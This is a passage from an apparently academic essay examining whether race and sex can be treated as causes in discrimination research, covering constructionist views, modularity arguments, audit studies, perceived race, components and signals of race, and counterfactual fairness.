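Haslanger replies that people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Hippocrates thought an excess of black bile caused cancer, and people once believed that monarchs got their authority from God, but both cancer and monarchs existed. She also doubts that false beliefs about racial natures explain much of today's inequality. In education, for instance, she points to segregated housing, differences in wealth and schools funded by property taxes. These would still hold some groups back even if everyone stopped believing in racial natures. Her reply shows that people who talk about race are often talking about something real. A skeptic could still accept all these facts and describe them as facts about "racialized groups".

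Biological realism and skepticism can avoid Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, but only for race. Mossé and colleagues point out that avoiding it altogether would require a similar view of every category that might be a basis for wrongful discrimination, including gender. Such a view is implausible for religion, which is neither a biological population nor an illusion.

### Hard cases for thick constructionism

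Suppose a woman has Black ancestors but everyone around her takes her to be white. Saying that she is "passing" suggests that she is really Black and the others are mistaken. A thin constructionist can agree, provided that ancestry counts for more than looks. Haslanger, however, says that someone who passes is not a member of the racialized group, because race is a social position and this woman does not occupy that group's position. But the woman may live in fear of discovery, and it is natural to say she fears that people will discover her race. Mills's criteria allow a fuller description, because her ancestry and her own awareness of it support classifying her as Black, while public awareness supports classifying her as white. But a list of criteria does not determine her race when the criteria conflict.

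Mossé and colleagues think thin accounts struggle with passing, one of the limited cases in which people have some control over their race. But passing seems awkward for both sides to explain.

They make the same complaint about people whose classification changes when they move to another country. Michael Root observes that a person whom Americans classify as Black would probably not count as Black in Brazil. Her looks and ancestors are the same in both countries. A thin constructionist could answer that the two countries draw the lines between looks and ancestries in different places, so she belongs to one thin category in the United States and another in Brazil.

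This answer does not fully work for Brazil, where, as Haslanger notes, education and class also affect how a person is classified. Two people with the same looks and ancestry could then belong to different races, which no thin account allows. Brazil is also a problem for Haslanger's own definition, so she suggests amending its second condition to let economic and educational status combine with bodily features in marking a person for a social position.

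The third case is a white student at a historically Black university. If a person's college partly constitutes their race, it might seem that white students could become Black, or at least less white, by enrolling. Critics see this as a sign that thick constructionism includes too much in the category of race.

Mossé and colleagues answer that a feature can be one constituent of race without being enough to change anyone's race. Many other facts about the white student stay the same, and people have very little control over most of them. This is a good answer to the claim that anyone could switch races at will. Following Haney-López, Mossé and colleagues add that even a choice that leaves a person's race unchanged can have racial meaning, and so is arguably part of what race is. This is less convincing, because a choice might have racial meaning only because of the chooser's race. For example,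 people may find a white student's enrollment at a historically Black university notable because they already regard her as white.

A better answer may be to separate what constitutes a social category from what makes someone a member of it. Historically Black colleges could be part of what makes being Black in the United States the social category it is, even though attending one does not make anybody Black. Derek Mobley would still be Black if he had gone elsewhere. An employer who rates Morehouse graduates lower could still be acting on part of what it means to be Black.

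### Deciding which features are constitutive

There is no agreed procedure for determining what constitutes race or sex, whereas chemists discovered what water consists of and the calendar defines which months are in summer. One test is to imagine that a feature has disappeared and ask whether the category would still exist. Philosophers who apply this test to race get different results. Haslanger thinks that without hierarchy there would be ethnic groups but no races. Jeffers thinks that races could remain. Joshua Glasgow thinks one can imagine any social fact disappearing while race remains, and concludes that race is not social at all. Each of them relies on a prior view of what race is, so the test cannot be used to decide which view is right.

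Philosophers also disagree about what kind of evidence should count. Glasgow looks to the ordinary meaning of the word "race", while Spencer uses official categories and population genetics. Haslanger asks what social critics need the concept for, and her later work also asks how best to make sense of a long history of racial thought and practice. Mossé and colleagues believe that no purely metaphysical boundary separates race or gender from its social surroundings, and that drawing a boundary requires moral judgment.

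Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open which facts constitute a social category. In their main example, Catholicism, they allow that belief in the Pope's infallibility may not be a constituent after all, and they say they will not explore the different philosophical approaches to deciding. They argue that a protected category must include some social facts, since otherwise discriminating by sex would be no worse than discriminating by earlobe shape, but this argument does not identify which ones. Their case against any particular causal model is therefore conditional. For example, a model that treats women's choice of department as an effect of sex is mistaken if that choice is part of what sex is.

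A correlation cannot establish the first half of that claim. The invented university's admissions records would look the same whether women's tendency to apply to History is an effect of their sex or part of what it is to be a woman there.

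## Whether a category can be changed while all else is held fixed

Statisticians doubted that race or sex could be a cause well before anyone brought constitutive relations into the debate. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that an attribute of a person cannot be a cause in an experiment. On the account he shared with Donald Rubin, a treatment has an effect on a unit (a patient, for example) only if that same unit could have received the treatment or gone without it. The effect is the difference between the two outcomes,

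Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is the outcome for unit u with the treatment and Y_c(u) the outcome without it. A patient can take a drug or not take it, and remains the same patient either way. Holland thought that a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit, so there would be nothing to compare. He and Rubin summed up their view in the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

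Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem with timing. If race is a treatment, people receive it at birth, so their later schooling, income and manner of speaking may be among its effects. Researchers usually isolate a cause by comparing people who are alike in other ways, but comparing people who are alike in these ways would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

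The standard answer is that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it in practice. The economist James Heckman said that Holland had confused measuring an effect with defining it. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) mentions Pearl's example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can alter it. Mossé and colleagues report that Weinberger makes a similar point about smoking. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can still learn what smoking does by comparing smokers with similar people who do not smoke.

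This answer rebuts the idea that an intervention must be feasible, but it assumes that one can say what the intervention would be. If the moon were lighter, its pull on the sea would be weaker, and it is clear what would have changed. It is much less clear what would be different about a person if only their race had changed.

### Eddie Murphy's makeup

Kohler-Hausmann accepts the standard answer and raises a different objection. She discusses "White Like Me", a 1984 sketch from the television comedy *Saturday Night Live*. Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white makeup, studies greeting cards and the soap opera *Dynasty*, and goes around New York as "Mr. White". He gets a free newspaper from a shop. On a city bus, a party starts once the last Black passenger gets off. A bank lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

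The sketch works like an audit study and shows a way around the practical obstacle. But the makeup changes only the signs of race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling the result the effect of race alone assumes that race is nothing more than its signs, so that white skin is like freckles. On a constructionist view, skin color matters because slavery, segregation and much else have given it a meaning, and the shopkeeper is responding to that meaning. She compares isolating race to measuring the effect of a country being Germany rather than Uruguay, with everything else held fixed. An analyst would have to remove the differences in history, institutions, language and culture, and it is hard to see what difference would remain.

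The credentials in an audit study raise the same problem. Suppose researchers give a Black and a white applicant identical high school diplomas. Many cities have segregated schools and have neglected the Black ones, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse. The researchers could instead name a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but employers might then make other assumptions about how the Black applicant came to attend it. They could choose an integrated school, but some cities have very few. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that researchers cannot present a credential in a race-neutral way, and that two identically worded résumés can describe applicants who are not equivalent.

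A defender of audit studies can accept that a name changes how an employer reads the rest of a résumé. If an employer trusts a diploma less when the name on the résumé is Lakisha, the name has affected how the employer treats the applicant, and the experiment has measured that effect correctly. The dispute is over whether to call it the effect of race alone. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people already believe that applicants with the credentials in the study deserve equal treatment whatever their race, not because the design isolates race.

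### The modularity argument

One might hope to isolate race or sex with a more detailed causal model, which has separate variables for schooling, neighborhood and so on. Kohler-Hausmann's later paper with Hu argues that this cannot work. Mossé and colleagues set out the argument in numbered steps, and a slightly fuller version runs as follows:

1. A person suffers direct discrimination on the basis of a category only if the category causes her to be treated worse.
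2. A causal model can represent the effects of a category only if the category is modular, so that one can change it independently of the model's other variables.
3. Social facts partly constitute race, sex and religion, and nobody can change a category independently of what constitutes it.
4. Therefore, causal models that include such a category along with its constituents misdescribe discrimination.

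Cholesterol levels are a simple example of variables that are not modular. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) starts with a case in which total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A standard causal model lets an analyst set all three variables to any values. But it is logically impossible for someone to have an LDL level of 120, an HDL level of 70 and a total of 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190.

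Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that Catholicism is not modular either. An analyst who wants to know how being Catholic affects an outcome such as hiring might draw a diagram with separate variables for being Catholic, attending Sunday Mass, and believing in the Pope's infallibility and the resurrection of Christ. It is unclear whether the arrows should run from these beliefs and practices to being Catholic, or the other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both diagrams because they do not think one can say what Catholicism is without mentioning such beliefs and practices, or what these are without mentioning Catholicism.

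They then intervene on the diagram by replacing Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. If the model is modular, nothing else changes. All Catholics go to synagogue on Saturdays, but Catholicism means what it did before and keeps its connection with papal infallibility, the seven sacraments and infant baptism. The analyst could even delete the link with the resurrection and go on drawing conclusions about Catholics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider this absurd because such changes could alter what it means to be a Catholic, and there would be no reason to expect employers to treat Catholics as they do now.

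The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had earlier made a similar complaint about a model of gas flow in a carburetor, in which no equation can change without affecting the others. Pearl replied that an analyst can stipulate an intervention even if no tool exists to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that a social category may become something else when part of it is changed. If so, an analyst can't predict its new effects from its old ones, just as a chemist can't predict from the properties of water how a molecule will behave after losing a hydrogen atom.

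Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly object to how causal models treat sex. One of Pearl's diagrams for the Berkeley case has arrows from sex to career objectives and to choice of department. They reply that math is "a male-y thing", meaning that more men than women apply to study it and that decision-makers associate it with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such facts are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, one cannot trust the prediction that Maths, in the invented university, would still favor men by 5 percentage points if women applied there as often as men, because that change might also alter what the admissions committee takes being a woman to mean. They also doubt that the prediction would help, because the question is whether admissions are discriminatory in the present world, where people do associate math with men.

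### Ways to resist the argument

The premise that discrimination requires the category itself to be a cause is probably the easiest to give up. Several defenders of causal tests replace the category with people's perceptions of it or with signals of it. Critics of these tests also reject this premise, since Kohler-Hausmann thinks that calling an act discriminatory partly evaluates it, and that no causal finding can supply that evaluation. So both sides could accept that the argument is valid but disagree about what to conclude from it.

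Standard causal models require modularity, but there are other kinds. Beckers and colleagues have developed models that can include both a whole and its parts. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which a different present implies a different past. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the idea by asking how many people would have used the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump. Voter turnout or other earlier events would also have had to be different. Standard statistical models exclude such questions. The 2024 paper allows them, so it can define fairness criteria without assuming that social categories are modular. The argument that these categories are not modular also requires a category and its constituents to appear in the same model. Mossé and colleagues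 avoid this by giving each its own model.

The premise about constitution depends on thick constructionism. If sex is only a bodily trait, women's choice of department is not part of it, and an analyst can change one without the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think causal modelers have such a trait in mind. Pearl labels the variable "Gender" in his simpler Berkeley diagram, and they relabel it "Sex" because they believe this is more accurate. Their objection to treating sex as only a bodily trait, the comparison with earlobes, is moral. It may be right, but it does not show that the variable is not modular.

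A model can also give wrong predictions without confusing causes with constituents. Suppose the Maths committee favors men because it seldom sees applications from women. If more women applied, its preference might fade, and the figure of 5 points would be wrong. The model would have left out a cause, which an analyst could fix by adding a variable for the committee's expectations and an arrow to it from the share of women among applicants. Showing that the model mistook a constituent for a cause would require a separate reason to think that choice of department is part of what sex is.

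A similar reply applies to the diploma example. A structural equation can give a diploma less weight when the applicant is Black, just as sex makes a difference in Maths but not in History. Mossé and colleagues object that such an interaction makes sense only if race and education are already separate variables, so adding it assumes that there is no modularity problem. This is fair, but the fact that employers read the same diploma differently doesn't show that race and education are inseparable either.

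### One Catholic and all Catholics

The most serious worry is that the argument treats what is true of a category as true of its members. Many Catholics skip Mass, and Catholicism stays the same when one of them does. An experimenter can therefore tell an employer that an applicant is a Catholic who never goes to Mass, and observe the response, without imagining that every Catholic goes to synagogue. Audit studies change individual applications, so what would happen if the whole category changed may be irrelevant to them.

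Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate this objection. They describe two Catholics: John, who accepts all the standard teachings, and Clara, who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six. They agree that we can easily imagine such people and observe how others treat them. But they say that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relations, and that John and Clara matter only as evidence about those relations. The papacy is a Catholic institution whatever Clara thinks of it. If an employer treats John and Clara differently, an analyst cannot call the difference the effect of believing in the Pope apart from Catholicism, because the employer still regards this as a Catholic belief.

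This is a good answer to analysts who make general claims. An estimate of the effect of sex apart from choice of department does not show how a university would treat women in a society where they chose the same departments as men. Comparisons between individuals may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of large reforms. Mossé and colleagues accept that scale matters. They point out that an audit study could send recruiters in a city so many résumés from people named Jamal that the recruiters changed their minds about how common the name is among Black people. In most audits, though, the changes are small enough to ignore this possibility.

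The answer has less force against the narrower question of whether a particular employer would have treated a particular applicant differently if her file had described her differently. The social meaning of Catholicism stays the same in that comparison, as it must, because the employer may be reacting to that meaning. Someone suing over a rejected application may not need to know anything more general.

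Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, makes a similar point about race. Leavitt agrees that the traits people associate with a race are part of the category, but holds that descent, actual or presumed, determines who belongs to it. A white man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn, is still white, even if a prosecutor finds his file surprising. Either race can therefore be combined with any neighborhood or criminal record, although some combinations are unusual. Race would then differ from cholesterol, where some combinations are impossible.

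Not everyone will agree that descent determines category membership. On Paul Taylor's account, a person's housing and employment help determine her race, so some combinations of race, housing and employment might be impossible. Leavitt's point also seems to fit race better than religion, since people can convert. Still, the argument from modularity has to show more than that certain social facts help constitute a category. It also has to show that those facts cannot vary for an individual while her membership stays the same, and the case of Clara suggests that they often can.

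### Specifying the category first

A counterfactual about one person can still be unclear. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine that a lender's software rejects Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year. One explanation might be that she would have received the loan if she had earned $60,000, and another that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. Evaluating the second explanation requires knowing what the non-Latina Nora is like. She could be the same woman with a different surname on the form, have different ancestors but the same education and job, or have grown up in another neighborhood and inherited more money. The software might reject one of these women and accept another, so nobody can say whether the explanation is true until someone specifies what being Latina involves.

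Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this difficulty also arises outside causal models. Philosophers have evaluated counterfactuals by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. This method requires a judgment about which similarities matter, and people who disagree about what race is may choose different worlds. The paper lists ten kinds of assumption that designers should make explicit. They should say, for example, which view of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

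Kasirzadeh and Smart also suggest that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the view that race is a biological attribute. This seems too strong. They consider skepticism and a form of constructionism that aims at social justice, but they overlook thin constructionism. They also make the common mistake of assuming that counterfactual fairness keeps a person's other features the same. Their demand that designers specify the category first does not depend on either the suggestion or the assumption.

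### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers specify categories with a new kind of diagram, called a constitutive diagram. It would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make a category what it is. Unlike the arrows in a causal diagram, its links would have no order in time. A diagram for sex might include the association between men and mathematics.

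An analyst using a constitutive diagram would ask how the social meaning of being a woman would change if men and women chose the same departments, whereas with a causal model she would ask how much of the gap in admissions would remain. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the distinction with Oona, a child who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether her parents would let her watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Mossé and colleagues regard both as causal questions, but constitutive diagrams are designed for the one about norms.

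In 2022 Carey and Wu presented constitutive diagrams to machine learning researchers as one solution to the problems of causal models. However, the proposal is only a sketch, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not include a finished diagram of sex or race in their paper. They also say that one would need a moral theory to decide which practices are discriminatory.

In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) draw constitutive relations as arrows with circular heads, to distinguish them from causal arrows. When two variables help define each other, as race and socioeconomic history may, the circular arrows form a loop. The causal diagrams in this literature cannot contain loops, because an effect comes after its cause. The notation therefore shows where a causal analysis has to stop, but it does not provide another method.

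Bynum and colleagues get around the problem by keeping social categories out of the diagram. They treat a category as a way of dividing people into groups, whose members need not have anything in common, and they allow at most one constitutive feature as a variable. In one example, a hiring committee notices a gender imbalance among its applicants, although it knows that each group wants to apply at about the same rate. The committee estimates how a booth at each career fair would affect applications from each gender, then picks the fairs that would reduce the imbalance most. Nobody has to work out what a woman would have done if she had been a man. This method is a sensible way to reduce a disparity that people already consider unfair, but it can't show whether an employer rejected a woman because of her sex.

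The work of Beckers and colleagues suggests what researchers would have to add to a constitutive diagram before they could calculate with it. They supplement causal equations with constraints, which are rules about which values can occur together. One of their models includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the conversion formula as a constraint, and predicts that a patient will suffer heatstroke at 40°C or above. Suppose it is 35°C, which is 95°F. If an analyst sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 but keeps the equation for Celsius, the model has no solution, because 35°C and 104°F violate the constraint. She has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation first. The constraint then gives 40°C, and the model predicts heatstroke.

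This works because there is an exact formula for converting temperatures. A formula may not be enough if the parts of a whole have different effects. For example, total cholesterol could rise because of LDL, which damages the arteries, or HDL, which helps protect them, so the effect of a rise in the total is unclear.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no formula for sex or race. A constitutive diagram for the invented university could show that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex is there. But to calculate how many women Maths would admit without that association, an analyst would also need a rule for how the meaning of sex depends on the association, and an equation for how the committee responds to that meaning. She also couldn't use the diagram to work out how much of the current 13.5-percentage-point gap is due to discrimination.

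## Testing perceptions, signals or components instead of the category

An audit study changes the name on a résumé, not anyone's race. Defenders of causal tests disagree about whether this counts as changing the employer's belief about the applicant's race, one component of race, or a signal of race. The answer affects what a study may hold fixed and what a positive result proves.

### The decision-maker's perception

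Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the employer's belief about an applicant's race as the cause, rather than the race itself, because nobody can change an applicant's race but the employer could have believed it was different. The effect of perceived race is the difference between the decision the employer would make if she believed the applicant was Black and the one she would make if she believed he was white.

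The treatment occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, and this moment determines what an analyst may control for. Anything settled earlier is a background variable, and the analyst should compare people who are alike in it. Anything that happens later may result from the perception, so controlling for it can hide discrimination. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, compares this mistake to asking whether smoking kills while controlling for lung cancer, which would leave out the deaths that smoking causes through lung cancer. An analyst studying sex discrimination in a firm's salaries should control for employees' years of education but not for their supervisors' ratings, which may be lower for women because the supervisors know they are women.

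Courts sometimes want controls that Greiner and Rubin's method rules out. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), a government expert used 20,059 traffic stop forms from a North Carolina sheriff's office to estimate how being Latino affected whether a driver received a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge found the evidence unsatisfactory, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as a driver's manner toward the officer. But an officer observes a driver's manner only after seeing the driver, and may judge it differently if the driver is Latino, so the method rules out such controls, as Kohler-Hausmann points out.

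A positive result shows that a decision-maker's belief about race changed her decision, but the method doesn't measure the effects of anything that happened earlier. In the invented university, applicants choose a department before the admissions committee learns their sex, so the method detects the 5 points by which Maths favors men but not the difference in which departments men and women apply to. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner says the method works well only if we are willing to "exonerate" the decision-maker for earlier events. The law usually doesn't hold employers responsible for the schools their applicants attended. It may not exonerate a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest. If stereotypes shaped that interest, we may not want an analyst to take it as given. Choosing where the analysis starts is therefore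 partly a judgment about who is responsible for what.

The method also needs a specific decision-maker, such as a firm or a jury. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, excludes the effect of gender on salaries nationwide and the effect of a candidate's race on an election, because there is no single moment at which "the public" perceives someone's race. Even with a jury, the effect may exist only in some cases. Greiner says that an analyst studying how a murder victim's perceived race affects the choice between a death sentence and life in prison must consider only cases in which the same jury would have convicted the defendant of a capital offense whichever race it perceived the victim to be. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake an effect on convictions for an effect on sentences.

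### What a prosecutor perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that a researcher still has to say what a decision-maker perceives when perceiving race. On a thin view, the decision-maker perceives something like skin color or ancestry, separate from everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend a thick view, on which perceiving someone as Black brings to mind associations and expectations that affect how the decision-maker reads the rest of the file.

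They illustrate this with a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick in a society that believes in witches. If she has warts and a pointed hat, onlookers see a witch casting a spell with a wand. If she has neither, they see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. Her movements are the same in both cases, but the onlookers perceive a different action as well as a different kind of person.

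Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. Researchers would normally want to estimate

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is the charging decision, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), X is everything else in the file, and E is the average over all cases. Suppose two files both give Brownsville, which is largely Black, as the place of arrest. A Black arrestee is "expected" there and a white one is "unexpected", so the same word tells the prosecutor different things. Prior arrests raise the same problem. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, a clean record will seem more surprising for a Black arrestee. Making the files alike in one respect makes the arrestees different in another.

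Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace X in the formula with DX, which stands for a criminal record seen as a Black or a white person's record. They also reject the usual statistical description, in which race and criminal record are separate factors that interact. In their view, the prosecutor always responds to a record as belonging to a particular person.

They support the thick view with research in psychology and economics. Several studies they cite found that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record. They also cite Kunda and Thagard (1996) for the finding that people tend to regard a push as violent if a Black person does it, and are less likely to if a white person does. Signs of social status also affect how people perceive race. Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that people more often categorized individuals in high-status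 clothing as white and those in low-status clothing as Black.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report the direction of these effects but not their size. The findings make a purely thin view of perception implausible, but they don't show how much race changes a prosecutor's reading of a written file. A push is more ambiguous than a statement that someone has two prior arrests.

The thick view matters most for interpreting results. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a 2022 study in which Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges, prior arrests and other recorded details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Another study found that prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanors more often than comparable Black people. On the usual definition,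 this would be discrimination against white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think whether it is discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to treat prior arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily, a prosecutor might be right to give a Black person's prior arrests less weight, and the gap would not be discriminatory. By the same reasoning, equal charging rates would not rule out discrimination if the prosecutor ought to have given those arrests less weight.

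Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also find that researchers choose controls inconsistently. Many say they want to measure the whole effect of perceived race, but then control for social class or criminal record. If perceiving someone as Black includes beliefs about their class or record, these controls remove part of the effect. A researcher may have a good reason to remove it, such as thinking that only people with similar records are entitled to equal treatment. But that is a moral reason, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it.

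Greiner had already answered a similar objection in 2010, when two critics said that an employer might value education differently after learning an applicant's race or sex. He replied that an analyst can control for years of schooling because they are settled before the employer learns either. The employer decides how much those years count only afterward, and that decision is one way the employer discriminates. The same distinction applies to the prosecutor, since the number of prior arrests is fixed and only the interpretation of it varies.

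This is a good defense of the measurement. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's revised formula would require the same experiment with the same files and produce the same number. But Greiner's reply does not show that every such difference is discriminatory. He assumes that a year of education should count equally for men and women, which few people would dispute. It is less obvious that an arrest should count equally if the police did not arrest people equally.

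Greiner and Rubin also assume that it makes no difference how the decision-maker comes to perceive someone's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt this, because a name, a checkbox and a face may bring different associations to mind.

### A component of race

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) raise the related worry that researchers control the cues they show people but not what people perceive. They propose breaking race into components, or "sticks", such as name, dialect and neighborhood, and studying one that can vary. In one design, researchers expose decision-makers to a racial cue. In the other, they compare members of the same racial group who differ in one component, such as skin tone.

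When the treatment is a component, its timing depends on which component the researcher chooses. People acquire a dialect in childhood but may change neighborhoods at forty. If the treatment is the neighborhood, the researcher can control for schooling that someone finished before moving there, but not for a job they found afterward. If the treatment is a name that an employer sees, the researcher can control for everything else on the application. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) call this approach a "partial solution" to the problem that most of a person's life comes after their race.

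They recommend studying components that can be changed but are closely correlated with race, such as surnames. In their table, about 90 percent of people named Washington are Black and 98 percent of people named Yoder are white. Studying components can also reveal differences that racial categories conceal. The slides cite research finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. These are correlations, but they suggest that the importance of a component varies from place to place.

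A positive result concerns only the component tested. A study that varies dialect shows how people respond to dialect, and learning about race from it requires an account of how dialect is related to race, which the bundle metaphor does not provide. Researchers also cannot simply add up the effects of the components to get the effect of race. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whose name or college suggests that he is Black, and a Morehouse graduate with a distinctively Black name applies. Changing only his name or only his college makes no difference, because the other still suggests that he is Black. Each component therefore has no effect when tested alone, even though the employer rejects every applicant he believes to be Black.

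Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor suggests one stick can change without altering the effects of the others. This objection applies the modularity argument she and Hu made to components, and like that argument, it is weaker against an experiment with one résumé.

The political scientist Tom Pepinsky welcomed the proposal in an early response, *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), but raised a different doubt. He suspected that researchers were varying the conditions under which people encounter race, rather than race itself or its components (the "sticks").

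### A signal of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, also denies that the name on a résumé is a part of race. What mattered about the names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study was the race that employers would infer from them, so another name common among white women would have served as well as Emily. Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal. In his simplest model, a category C, such as race, affects a signal S, which affects an outcome Y:

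C → S → Y.

The experimenter gives the signal S the value it would have had if the category C had been different, while C stays the same. A Black applicant gets the name he might have had if he were white, but he is still Black. This differs from an ordinary intervention, which makes a variable independent of its usual causes. If employers knew that a computer had assigned the names, they could not infer race from them. The test works because employers read an assigned name as they would any other.

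Weinberger considers a model in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications, because earlier discrimination may have denied someone the chance to gain them. An audit study holds qualifications fixed, so a difference in callbacks shows only the direct effect, which occurs when the employer identifies the applicant's race. It does not measure how much race has affected the person's prospects overall. Weinberger says that holding qualifications fixed is a moral choice, since they too are affected by race and carry information about it. A researcher who does this assumes that an employer who relies on qualifications is not thereby discriminating.

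He thinks this model also shows a limitation of Greiner and Rubin's proposal. "Perceived race" cannot replace race in the model, because the current employer's perception does not explain how the applicant got her qualifications. He also thinks it does not matter exactly when someone first perceives the applicant's race, or how many people sit on the hiring committee, as long as the signal reaches them.

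Some tests compare situations where a signal is visible with situations where it is hidden, so researchers do not need to alter anyone's signals. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot identify a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers take race into account.

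Weinberger disagrees with Kohler-Hausmann mainly about social construction. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. She argues that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss the point, because people make way for Royals, not for capes. Weinberger agrees that being a Royal is more than wearing a cape, but he thinks dressing a non-Royal in a cape is still a good way to test whether people defer to Royals.

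Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. It is a social fact that people pay far more for an original than for a nearly identical forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The result would show how authenticity affects price, even though being authentic is not the same as being labeled authentic. He thinks race can likewise be a socially constructed status distinct from the signals people use to detect it.

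A critic could reply that this works only on a thin view of race. A researcher has to separate the signals she changes from the features she holds fixed. This is easy if race consists of looks and ancestry, but on a thick view some features of an application may be both signals of race and parts of it. A study that changes an applicant's name but not his college or neighborhood would then hold part of his race fixed. Weinberger answers that constructionists need not think race is made up of its signals. This is convincing for names, since hardly anyone thinks that being called Jamal makes a person Black. It is less convincing for housing, which Paul Taylor counts as part of a person's race. The comparison with art does not help here, because who painted a picture is settled before anyone labels it, whereas on a thick view the way other people have treated someone may help determine that person's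 race.

Weinberger accepts that his method works best with isolated signals in narrow experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan's test would have failed if employers could have inferred race from an applicant's college or neighborhood. Face-to-face meetings are even harder to test. He describes a play in which actors of the opposite sex performed the 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't settle whether Clinton's sex hurt her, because people interpret a smile differently in a man. A fairer test might have the actor smile less, but then other gestures would need changing too, and there is no clear point at which to stop. Weinberger concludes that in such cases the causal question may have no clear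 meaning.

He also leaves out discrimination through indirect proxies, such as redlining, in which lenders treat mostly minority zip codes differently. Software that scores applicants on their schools and zip codes is therefore a harder case for him than an employer who reacts to a name.

Even so, Weinberger thinks the law needs some causal test. An employer is generally free to reject an applicant out of personal dislike, so a law against race discrimination has to distinguish rejection out of dislike from rejection because of race. He argues that there would be no such distinction if changing a person's race meant changing everything about the person.

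### Mistaken perceptions

About 75 percent of people named Jefferson are Black and 19 percent are white, according to Wasow and Sen's table. Suppose an employer sees an application from a white man named Jefferson, assumes he is Black and rejects him for that reason.

This case is easy under Greiner and Rubin's approach, because the treatment is the employer's belief about the applicant's race. That belief changed the decision, so the applicant's actual race is irrelevant. The case is less clear under Sen and Wasow's proposal. The name affected this applicant's chances as it would have affected a Black applicant's, but describing race as a bundle of components doesn't settle whether someone with only one of them can suffer race discrimination.

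Weinberger defends a model in which perceptions of race have to be accurate. He acknowledges that the white applicant would then not count as a victim of racial discrimination, a consequence he calls "potentially controversial". His reason is that people usually perceive race accurately, by their society's standards, and that discrimination generally depends on this. He compares the exceptions to a case in which classmates tease a girl for a birthmark and continue after it disappears. That possibility does not change how the birthmark ordinarily causes her distress.

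This simplification may be reasonable in a model of a whole society, but it is a poor way to judge an individual complaint. The employer treated the white Jefferson as he would have treated a Black one, and for the same reason. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue that a person can suffer race discrimination whatever their "true" race. In their view, the wrong is responding to the harmful social meanings of race and thereby renewing them.

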